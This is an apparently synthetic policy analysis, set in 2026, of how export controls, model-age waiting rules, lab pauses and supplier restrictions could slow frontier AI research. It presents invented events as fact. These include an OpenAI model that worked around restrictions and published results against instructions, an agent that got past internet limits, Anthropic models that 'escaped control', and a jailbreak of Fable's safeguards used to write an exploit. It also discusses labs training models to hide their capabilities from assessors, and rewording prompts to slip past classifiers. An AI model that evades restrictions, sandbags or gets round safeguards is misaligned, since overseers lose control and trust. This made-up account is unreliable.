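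Stanford University's 2026 AI Index (quoted in Business Today, 2026) calls the US-China gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. A small lead in a score can still take months to close, so this doesn't contradict the other estimates. A Chinese lag of about six to eight months in general capability seems most plausible for the first half of 2026.

### Why the gap doesn't measure the controls

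Epoch's comparison of Chinese and US models starts in 2023, after the first controls had taken effect, so it has no baseline from before them. No one knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. They set Chinese labs back at least seven months if those labs would otherwise have caught up by now, but very little if a lack of money would have kept them just as far behind.

Chinese labs' lag has stayed fairly steady at about seven months, which means they have progressed about as fast as the American leaders, even though Lin's estimate suggests they had at most a tenth of the compute. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, losing 90% of research compute made progress about six times slower. At a sixth of the American pace, Chinese labs would have fallen almost three years further behind between the start of 2023 and May 2026.

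This comparison is loose, because the simulations describe a later stage of AI development and hold compute constant after the cut, while Chinese compute kept growing. Still, the most likely explanation is that reproducing other labs' advances is much easier than making new ones. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at the summit that once someone has shown that an approach works, Chinese teams are confident they can reproduce it within months. He was less confident about unsolved problems, and blamed a shortage of people willing to take risks as well as limits on chip production.

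Distillation ties the two groups together even more closely, since each better American model is also a better source of training data. The gap could therefore stay small even if the controls substantially reduced Chinese labs' ability to find new methods themselves. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening because American labs keep most of their models closed. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

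Chinese executives have an incentive to blame the export controls, which they want lifted, but their labs' small training runs and trouble serving customers support their claims of a compute shortage. The controls very probably made the shortage worse and left less compute for research. There is no good estimate of how many months this delayed the labs.

### Five weeks without chip-design software

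In 2025 the US also briefly restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Engineers can't design a modern chip without this software, and three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate the market. In late May the Commerce Department told them that they needed licences to sell it to China. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, during a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own restrictions on rare earth exports. For Synopsys, the restriction lasted just under five weeks, from May 29 to July 2.

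Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts almost immediately. In September it blamed weak results in its ready-made chip design business partly on the restriction, because Chinese customers had started fewer projects. But the episode can't show how much a lasting ban would have slowed Chinese chipmakers, let alone AI labs, because a new chip takes far longer than five weeks to design and customers could keep using software already installed on their own computers.

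The software ban shows that a government can cut off a tool within days, and may restore access just as fast if the other side controls something the government needs. The ban also gave Chinese companies a good reason to switch to domestic software before the next one. A supplier of AI models has more immediate control, because most closed models run in data centres where the supplier can end a customer's access at once.

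### What applies to US labs

The chip controls aim to keep Chinese labs behind American ones without limiting how fast American labs can go. They may even help the American labs. When Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China, Nvidia executive Colette Kress said the new export rule would not reduce the company's overall revenue because unmet demand for advanced chips was so strong. Other buyers will take the chips that Chinese companies can't use, and some of those buyers are probably frontier labs.

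Cutting compute at all the leading labs should slow the frontier more than the same percentage cut has slowed the Chinese labs, because none of the leading labs would have a more advanced model to copy. Each would have to find its next improvements with its own reduced compute. If the limit covered only one company, that company could learn from its unrestricted competitors, much as DeepSeek has, and might stay only a few months behind them.

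The Chinese labs' ways of adapting are more likely to carry over to a cap on US labs. Labs under a cap would have the same reasons to run smaller experiments, make their models cheaper to serve and rent compute that the rules don't count. BIS took three years to write an explicit rule against renting chips abroad, and by then data centres had opened across South-East Asia to serve that trade. A cap on US labs would therefore need to count rented compute from the start, as felipecalerof suggests.

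## Limits on the AI models labs use in their own research

A government could also let labs keep their chips but restrict which AI models their researchers may use. A lab could still train and sell new models, but its staff would have to do AI research with older or weaker models, or with none.

### Bans, score limits and waiting periods

The strictest limit would ban labs from using any AI in their research. The delay would depend mainly on how much AI had been speeding up a lab's work. The ban would also disrupt training, because labs use language models to filter their data and grade their models' answers. Labs would need an exemption for this work or have to go back to simpler software and human graders.

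A milder rule would let labs use any model below a fixed score, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their research tools would keep improving until they reached the limit. The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed limit could work in a single country only if it was fairly high, presumably because labs elsewhere would otherwise have much better tools.

Labs under such a limit would have a reason to make their models look weak. A lab might train a model to fail tests of AI research skill and then use it for research anyway. The group thinks assessors could probably catch this by training the model on research tasks to bring out any hidden skill, and by having AI auditors search the lab's work for attempts to hide it. A lab could also stay under a limit on a broad score like the ECI without cheating, by building a specialised model that is excellent at running experiments and mediocre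 at everything else.

OpenAI has proposed its own capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It thinks the most promising basis for them is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, used alongside other tests. The thresholds would determine when a developer has to demonstrate its safeguards before going further, but they wouldn't restrict which models its researchers may use.

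The AI Futures Project would prefer a model-age rule to a fixed score, with labs waiting perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it in their research. Regulators wouldn't have to measure a model's capabilities, but they would have to define when its training ended, and labs can keep training a model after they release it. If an updated model kept its original date, a lab could keep teaching an old model new skills without having to wait again.

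### Nine months behind

Epoch AI's data show the best models gaining 14 to 15 ECI points a year. At that rate, a nine-month lag would put a lab's research tools about 11 points behind its best model.

In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167. Under a nine-month rule, OpenAI's researchers would have had to work with something like GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025 and scores 154.7. Scores rose slightly faster than usual in between, which is why the gap is a little over 12 points. This comparison uses release dates, but the rule would count from the end of training. A model that finished training in December and came out in February would also have been allowed, so the real gap might have been smaller.

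Nobody has measured how much nine-month-old models would slow a lab down, but it can be roughly estimated. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each ECI point makes Anthropic's staff about 9% more productive, if the staff are right about how much AI helps them. Using models 11 points weaker would then divide their productivity by about 2.6. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and compute matter equally for finding better methods, the search for those methods would run at 1/√2.6, or 62%, of its former speed. Better methods account for three quarters of progress in her example and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be about 28% slower. After a year under the rule, the lab would be roughly three and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been.

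This estimate could easily be too high, since the economists think the staff overestimate their productivity. But Anthropic's staff said in October that their best internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If tools keep improving that fast, being nine months behind will soon matter more than estimated.

A lab could make up for some of the loss by running more copies of the permitted models or writing better software to direct them, because the rule limits neither. If the rule covered only frontier labs, a lab could also pay an outside company to design experiments or produce training data with the newest public model. The proposed bans on buying AI-generated data under a compute floor would also help here.

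If only the United States applied the rule, developers in China would have slightly better research tools than American labs were allowed to use, because the best Chinese models trail American ones by perhaps six to eight months.

### Why the effect grows as progress speeds up

If AI progress doubled in speed, nine-month-old models would be twice as far behind the newest ones. The rule also interrupts the loop in which a better model speeds up the research that produces its successor.

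For example, suppose that a lab gains 15 points a year now, and that its research doubles in speed whenever its tools improve by 15 points. C is the number of points it has gained since the start and t is the time in years. Without the rule, progress follows this equation:

dC/dt = 15 × 2^(C(t)/15)

With the rule, the speed of research depends on the models of nine months earlier:

dC/dt = 15 × 2^(C(t − 0.75)/15)

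Without the rule, the lab gains 16 points in the first nine months, and after about 17 months the equation gives infinite capability. With the rule, the lab gains 9 points in the first nine months, repeating its pace from the nine months before the rule because it is working with the same tools again. It then gains 14 points in the next nine months and 23 in the nine after that. Progress still accelerates, but capability stays finite because, at any point, every model the lab may use over the next nine months already exists.

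The example doesn't account for compute shortages or for new ideas getting harder to find. Both would slow the unrestricted lab a good deal, so the rule would make less difference. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, because if they are right, the rule won't change much.

A limit on research models has an advantage over compute floors, which would cut research by about the same proportion however fast AI was improving. The group recommends choosing one or the other, not both, but would prefer a limit on risk to either. A fixed waiting period is the same for every model, even if one has just tried to deceive its developers and another has a strong safety case.

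### Public release before research use

Labs often use new models for weeks or months before releasing them. A nine-month rule would probably reverse this order, because a lab could sell a new model as soon as it was ready but its own researchers would have to wait to use it. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond, because people outside the labs would see what a model could do before labs used it to build the next one.

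Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules for public models might drive the most advanced capabilities into private systems. A model-age rule would address this by giving labs less to gain from keeping a model private. But the rule wouldn't force anyone to release a model, and some models may be too dangerous to release quickly. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Under a nine-month rule, a lab in that position would have an expensive model that it could neither sell nor use for research, and might be tempted to release it too soon.

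The group also wants to delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share the systems' goals instead of people's. The wait would give people nine months to study a model before it worked on the next one. That time would help most if the model's dangerous behavior showed up in ordinary use, and less if the model behaved well until it had research to sabotage.

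### Exceptions for testing and safety work

A strict ban on using new models in AI research could make it harder to make those models safe. Labs use AI to test and monitor new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If a lab could use only models at least nine months old for this work, it would have to monitor its newest model with much weaker ones.

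The AI Futures Project would therefore ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. But if a safety team uses the newest model to speed up the lab's training code, the rest of the lab can use the faster code too. The group suggests that labs could do all their safety research on a reserved share of compute and publish the results, as they would under a compute floor. Auditors could then look for new models doing research anywhere else, without deciding what each project was for. If exceptions proved too complicated or too easy to abuse, the group would drop them.

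Dropping the exceptions seems risky for a rule that lasts nine months. Safety researchers would lose the best tools for as long as everyone else, and they could not use a new model to help investigate its own failures.

### Rules about who may use the best model

In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access to it. He argued that the frontier would then by definition not advance, and that this would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should start by keeping its own staff from using it. Anthropic, which he considered the leader at the time, was using its best model for frontier research.

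The frontier would still advance under Howard's rule. Other labs could use the top model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to whichever lab had taken the lead. Meanwhile, the restricted lab could use its own second-best model or a competitor's. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to remarks by Dario Amodei in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the second-best lab was three months behind, the leader's research tools would be less than four ECI points worse, while every other lab's would improve. The rule would probably bring labs closer together without slowing progress much, and might even speed progress up.

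A related proposal would require any lab that uses a new model internally to offer it to researchers at competing labs too. The rule is meant to weaken the incentive to build research tools. If one lab has the best coding model and another has the best data for training AI to do science, the first lab can currently use its model to catch up in science. If both had the coding model, the lab with the better data could use it to stay ahead. Labs would then have less reason to spend heavily on research tools, because their competitors would also benefit. Safety teams at other labs could also examine models that would otherwise stay private, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach.

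But the immediate effect would probably be faster progress, as labs that had fallen behind got better tools. Labs would also keep building strong coding models because customers pay a lot for them. A lab that didn't want to share could offer competitors a weakened version or charge a prohibitively high price. Access also makes it easier for competitors to copy the leader's model through distillation.

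### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

No lab tried a nine-month rule in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work, mostly for security reasons.

| Lab | What stopped | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Length undisclosed, over several weeks before July 20 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
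| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced August 31 |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From September, until it trusted new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

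OpenAI came closest to a rule about research tools when it suspended its long-task model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model repeatedly worked around restrictions that would have made earlier models stop and report back. In one test, it published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

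Those results show that the model OpenAI suspended was useful for AI research. While training the small language model NanoGPT, it had found a better way to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Six later record-setting entries in a public NanoGPT contest cited the finding. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the finding when the company Prime Intellect tested that model on the task.

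OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access but gave no estimate of how much research the suspension had delayed.

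The episode is also an argument against releasing models to the public first. OpenAI's tests had missed these problems, and the company found them because a small number of people were using the model under close monitoring. Under a nine-month rule, customers might have discovered them instead. An exception for testing would have to be broad enough to allow this kind of trial, or staff would have to try the model on work other than AI research.

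The Hugging Face breach was one cause of the August pause. The other was a warning in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, its next model. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI says it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

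Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI used the time to separate its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and to monitor more of its models' activity. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, and a significant number of other Astra jobs had to wait. When OpenAI restarted its large run at the end of August, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

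According to OpenAI, the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden will continue because monitoring takes, by the company's estimate, about 20% as much compute as the model use it monitors. With that overhead and a fixed compute budget, a lab could run about 17% less monitored work. Over a year, this reduction could matter more than a two-week pause, although the overhead varies a lot between types of work.

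Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved their engineers to the security work. The figure comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and does not measure research output.

OpenAI's next pause, in September, was broader. It began after an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and queried an outside chatbot on September 20, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in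 additional safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said in November that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", which could mean lost business or lost research time.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments. By then, Anthropic had found that its models had escaped control during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security since April and now blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

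Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading labs, instead of each company deciding for itself when to stop. He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls, and building those was the main purpose of the extra time.

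On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. He said the delay gave the company time to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

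Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, given how close together the American labs are. Tech Trenches is skeptical, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will be able to check when training starts. The company had already told investors on October 26 that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to its business. It also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The article accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk.

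### Signs of an effect on pace

OpenAI says its security work delayed research, and there is little reason to doubt that. But the pauses are weak evidence of how much a lasting restriction would slow a lab. If a lab's ECI score rises 15 points a year, even a complete stop for two weeks would lower it by only about 0.6 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point, so a delay of this size would be very hard to see in the scores.

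Most of the pauses also stopped the training of new models, while researchers kept many of the tools they already had. The suspension of the long-task model and the limits on tool use are more relevant to a model-age rule. But OpenAI also moved engineers to build new security systems when it introduced those limits, so nobody can tell how much of any delay came from losing the models rather than the engineers' time. Some work may also have been only postponed, since a researcher who can't start a large run can still plan it, test parts of it on a smaller model and begin as soon as the pause ends.

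METR began its eleven weeks at Anthropic in August, during or soon after the company's summer pause. It still judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A few weeks without some training environments evidently didn't end the acceleration, though METR couldn't know how fast the models would have improved without the pause.

Competition probably kept the pauses short. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) calls OpenAI's August decision expensive and admirable, but notes that every week a company waits gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. She adds that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. OpenAI also says in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without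 similar safeguards.

Others thought the labs should have gone much further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints an August letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development altogether. Sanders reminded OpenAI of its promise to "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level before strong safeguards were ready. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab, and that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

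Events in the following months don't settle the disagreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work, which gives Irving some support, but each had its own security problems to fix, and neither stopped in response to the other.

### Anthropic's two-week wait

Anthropic has since voluntarily adopted a short model-age rule. In the same November essay, Amodei said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. He called the rule an experiment and said the wait might get longer. He also wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

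The effect of a wait depends on how fast models are improving. This table gives the number of ECI points by which research tools would trail the newest model:

| Pace of progress | 14 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, roughly the current rate | 0.6 | 3.7 | 11.3 |
| 30 points a year | 1.2 | 7.4 | 22.5 |
| 150 points a year | 5.8 | 37 | 112.5 |

A 14-day wait would barely slow Anthropic today, and the company might already spend that long testing a model before giving it to all its researchers. According to The Straits Times, Amodei wants to keep a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. A wait limits how many generations of models can each help build the next in a year. The maximum is 26 with a 14-day wait, about four with a 90-day wait, and one or two with a nine-month wait.

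The limit of 26 currently makes no difference, because training a new generation takes much longer than two weeks. It would matter if fully automated research could produce a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, as the policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicts in a comment that Zvi quotes. A two-week wait would slow that process at least 14-fold if each leap depended on using the previous model, but much less if labs could make most of the improvements with older models.

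Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work rather than capabilities research, and therefore what is exempt. Outside evaluators working within the company could check those decisions, but Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the labs have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised. Weak oversight matters little under a 14-day rule, because Anthropic would gain little from breaking it. If the wait were 90 days and progress were much faster, a lab that secretly used its newest model could gain a large advantage over competitors that obeyed the law.

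## Withholding AI research help from other developers

Amodei's 14-day rule restricts Anthropic's own researchers. A lab can also restrict researchers at other AI developers, without a new law, by refusing to sell them its models or by making the models less useful for building AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all moved to cut off access to models in 2026, and Anthropic did so partly to avoid speeding up AI development elsewhere.

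### How a supplier can restrict a model

The simplest way to withhold help is by contract. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude, and the company says such bans are standard across the industry (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The bans are hard to enforce because a rival lab's engineer asking for help with a bug looks much like any other programmer. A lab that is willing to break the contract loses little unless the supplier catches it.

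A supplier can also refuse customers because of where they are or who owns them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, mentions in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic's terms ban Chinese labs. But to enforce such a ban, the supplier has to know who is behind each account. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions.

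Under vetted access, the supplier must approve users before they get the model. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while only a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos 5. On its product page for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic invites people whose legitimate work the safeguards block to apply for verification in cybersecurity or the life sciences, but it lists no such programme for people who build AI.

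Suppliers also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and flag any in a forbidden category. Customers can't get past a classifier by using a false name, because the classifier checks the request, not the account. But it can't determine what the customer will do with the answer. A question about processing training data may look the same whether it comes from a frontier lab or a university.

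The supplier can refuse a flagged request or send it to a weaker model, which is called fallback. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the company's most recent Opus model answers instead, and the app tells the user. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason by default, but can set up fallback themselves.

### What Anthropic withheld in Fable 5

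Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists four subjects for Fable 5's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. It gives three examples of frontier AI development:

- building pretraining pipelines, the systems that run a model's first stage of training
- building distributed training infrastructure, the software that lets thousands of chips work on one model
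- designing accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models

Anthropic's main stated reason was concern about speeding up AI development, though it was uncertain how serious the risk was. In particular, it didn't want to help other developers build models as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms already banned competing models, and that a technical limit would stop the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

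A spokesperson later added a national security reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

These reasons would justify different restrictions. A limit based on safety would apply to labs with poor safeguards, one based on the contract to every competitor, and one based on national security mostly to China. Anthropic's classifier screens requests by type of work, so it treats careful and careless labs the same.

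In the version Anthropic released on June 9, Fable 5 answered these requests itself rather than refusing them or passing them to another model, but Anthropic made the answers worse without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to the passage describing this, on page 13 of a 319-page document. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had covered the other three subjects and promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to Opus.

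The company named three possible methods. It could change the user's prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers that alter a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which would train a small set of extra parameters to make the model less helpful with certain work.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures are a poor measure of how much help competitors would lose, because most of Anthropic's customers don't train frontier models. For example, if the affected organisations made 1% of all requests, about 3% of their requests would get a weaker answer.

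### The reaction

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included open-source researchers, who don't usually side with Anthropic, and also AI safety experts who normally do. Lambert called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety fears to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard's proposal that the leading lab give up its own best model was part of this backlash.

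Others worried about people who weren't competing with Anthropic. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead the company's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that cancer and Alzheimer's researchers also build AI models and might get worse help with that part of their work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a fear that academics could no longer test the model properly. If Fable weakened its answers whenever it detected AI research, a test of its research skills could give too low a score without the testers knowing.

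Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Lambert thought Anthropic was within its rights to restrict help with hacking and biology, where it told users what was happening, and asked why it didn't use a visible classifier for AI research too. Late on June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic agreed to do that, with flagged requests visibly falling back to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff."

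Lambert gave Anthropic credit for the quick change but thought the company had still damaged people's trust. Simon Willison, who had publicised the passage, also welcomed the change, which ended the secrecy but kept the restriction on AI research. He would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

### Hidden and visible limits

Anthropic hid the limits because it thought this would let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that getting this right takes time, whereas a hidden safeguard can be narrower.

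If users can see that a classifier has flagged a request, they can reword it until it gets through, or have a program try thousands of wordings. The supplier therefore has to block many harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, which Anthropic calls a safety margin in describing its hacking classifiers. If users instead get a slightly worse answer, they will find it much harder to tell whether a new wording has worked, so the supplier needs a smaller margin.

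Even a low false-positive rate is a problem when the forbidden work is rare. Suppose that 3 in every 10,000 requests are about frontier AI development. A classifier that catches all three but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will also flag about ten innocent requests. More than three quarters of the requests it sends to a weaker model will then be ones that Anthropic didn't want to restrict.

Some users noticed false positives right away. One asked Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and got Opus 4.8 instead. At first, even the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable's biology filter. Anthropic admitted that it had put robustness ahead of precision to launch sooner.

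But hidden limits have errors as well, and nobody can report them, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether Anthropic weakened it or the model simply made a mistake. Complaints about visible refusals help a supplier correct its classifier, and Anthropic would have lost most of that feedback. A hidden limit could also slow a competitor more than a refusal would, because the competitor's engineers might spend days on bad advice before giving up on it. The same risk would have made it hard for innocent users to trust Fable with any AI research.

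The secrecy might not have lasted anyway. Anthropic had announced the limits, so a well-resourced lab would have known to compare Fable's answers with those of other models. It might still have struggled to tell deliberate weakening from ordinary errors, especially if it had never seen Fable's best work on the same kind of problem.

### What happened in later Claude models

Anthropic still has the safeguard. Its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, lists a refusal category called "frontier_llm" for requests that could help develop competing models. The documentation covers Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 together and doesn't specify which models use which category. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards to each model's abilities, so the limits may differ among the six.

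The restriction has become less prominent. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of what the safeguards cover, and the product page for Fable 5.2 adds only chemistry. Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2 as well suited to machine-learning research. The model can change one part of a system at a time to see what that part contributes, and keep working to improve a score. Frontier labs do the same kind of work every day, so Anthropic is selling a good deal of research help to anyone who pays, whatever it still blocks.

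The documentation cites Anthropic's commercial terms to explain the category and does not mention the pace of AI development. This fits the critics' suspicion that the company mainly wants to protect its business, but it is weak evidence because developer documentation would naturally cite a contract.

Anthropic now charges for these refusals to make large-scale probing of the classifier more expensive. It doesn't charge for hacking refusals that come before any output, because it bills only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September, it counted frontier AI development as one of those categories. If that is accurate, the classifier has improved a lot since June, although Anthropic hasn't published the error rate for that category.

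The charge for refused requests is unlikely to deter a rival lab. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost about $40. A single request that included 200,000 tokens of code would cost $2. Anthropic's monitoring is probably a bigger obstacle. The company keeps data from Fable for 30 days by default, which gives it time to notice an account that triggers the same classifier thousands of times.

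If a customer uses automatic fallback, Anthropic may keep a conversation on a weaker model for about an hour after the first switch. This saves money on requests that the classifier would probably flag again, but a single false positive can leave a researcher with the weaker model for the rest of a working session.

### The export order of June 12

Two days after Anthropic changed its own limits, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 much more severely. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the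 Commerce Department had sent the order.

US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office could therefore lose access just as a customer in China would.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

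| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 early, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

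The government was worried about hacking, and there is no sign it wanted to slow AI research. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It also argued that if the government recalled models over a flaw this narrow, no frontier lab could release anything new.

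The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* is more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the government would have a reasonable case for intervening if people could easily get around them. The disagreement is mostly about whether Amazon's method was a serious breach. Anthropic's tests suggest it wasn't, though the company had a strong interest in that result.

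The government withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and some of its compute. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the restored model is slightly less useful to programmers than it was before.

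### The effect on research at Anthropic

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the order delayed research, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Anthropic said the suspension covered customers and users, but didn't say whether its American researchers could keep using the models internally.

The delay was probably small. Even if everyone at Anthropic had lost all AI tools for 18 days, and those tools had been doubling the pace of research, the company would have fallen nine days behind by the formula T(1 − 1/s). But the order covered only two models. Foreign staff could presumably still use Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was only modestly better at the long, independent work that matters most for research. If Mythos 5 made research 10% faster than Mythos Preview did, losing it for 18 days would have delayed the company by less than two days.

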